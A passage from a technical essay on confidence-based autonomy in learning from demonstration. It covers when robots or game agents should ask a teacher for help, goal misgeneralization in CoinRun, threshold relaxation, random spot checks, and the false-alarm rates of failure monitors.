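CBA takes its confidence from the same classifier that chooses the action. If the classifier has learned the wrong rule, its confidence may be just as high as if it had learned the right one. The distance test doesn't use the classifier, but it uses the same features, so neither test can detect a puddle that the robot can't sense.

A larger set of models helps only if the models disagree where the agent would otherwise make a mistake. In the method of Cohen and colleagues, if every policy on the list ignores puddles, they all predict "forward", the minimum probability across them is 1, and the agent walks into the water without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to expect any policy on the list to match the teacher perfectly, and they leave approximate matches to later research.

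Some changes hardly alter how a state looks. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand wall during training, so an agent can't tell whether its goal is the coin or the wall. If the coin is somewhere else in a later level, the agent may run past it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) studied whether an agent could avoid this type of error by asking for help. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley summarised the answer as mostly yes, but with "substantial weaknesses" in current methods.

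The same group found that sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar states did worse here than a simple rule of asking the teacher for help when a level was taking a long time. Elapsed time is useful because it doesn't depend on how the policy processes the scene. But it reveals problems late, so it suits games better than motorway driving.

The best general reply to this objection is to add independent checks. In CBA, the teacher's corrections are one such check, and the driving agent still needed them after it had almost stopped requesting demonstrations. Two checks that fail for different reasons are safer than one, but they will often fail together if they rely on the same sensors and demonstrations.

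### Thresholds that relax too soon

An agent allowed to act on its own too early may not detect that it still needs demonstrations. CBA recalculates its confidence thresholds only when it receives a demonstration. Once the agent is confident in every state it visits, it stops requesting them, and its thresholds stay the same unless the teacher corrects it. This may be why Judah and colleagues' version of CBA stopped making requests and ended up with a mediocre policy.

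Requiring a minimum number of test points for each boundary would delay the first relaxation. After that, random checks, in which the agent asks at a random fraction of steps even though the state looks familiar, can catch errors that the gate misses. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues includes such checks for much the same reason.

The rarer the agent's confident mistakes are, the longer the teacher's checks take to find one. If the agent makes a confident mistake in 1% of its steps and the teacher checks 5% of them, the checks will find a mistake about once every 2,000 steps, which is too slow to prevent many accidents. But the checks do give a fair estimate of the error rate in the states the agent now reaches, which demonstrations from difficult states don't. If 300 independent checks find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. A programmer could make the agent's autonomy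 depend on a result like this, and withdraw it if later checks find more mistakes.

### Keeping the gate on after training

A policy is usually frozen when training ends, but Chernova and Veloso propose leaving Confident Execution running so that the agent can notify its user of system errors and unexpected input. They argue that this would be a useful safety feature for robots that work alone for long periods, since it requires only a comparison with the thresholds at each timestep. They say the idea needs further study, and the driving experiment didn't test it.

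The distance test would probably detect most of the sensor faults that the gate catches. If a damaged sensor on the highway car showed the next vehicle 500 units away, when the normal range ends at 25, the state would be far from every demonstration and the gate would catch the fault. But the gate would miss faults that produce plausible readings. If the sensor froze at 20, for example, the state would look ordinary and the car would keep driving.

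Later research on failure detection used different scores and policies, but it gives some idea of what to expect. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the best score for each task had a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of failures and raises a false alarm in 25% of successful runs. If a trained robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, the monitor would raise about 255 alarms, of which fewer than 8 would be real, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

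AutoIntervene did much better in its handover test, calling the operator in all ten disturbed runs and in none of the ten ordinary ones. Ten ordinary runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four, because a monitor with that rate would still have about a 6% chance of raising no alarms in ten runs. A monitor that someone will rely on for months needs to be tested on thousands of ordinary runs.

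The comparison with the thresholds takes little compute, but the monitor as a whole is demanding. The robot has to keep its demonstrations and search them at every decision, and someone has to be on call. Every false alarm interrupts the work and requires the robot to stop safely.
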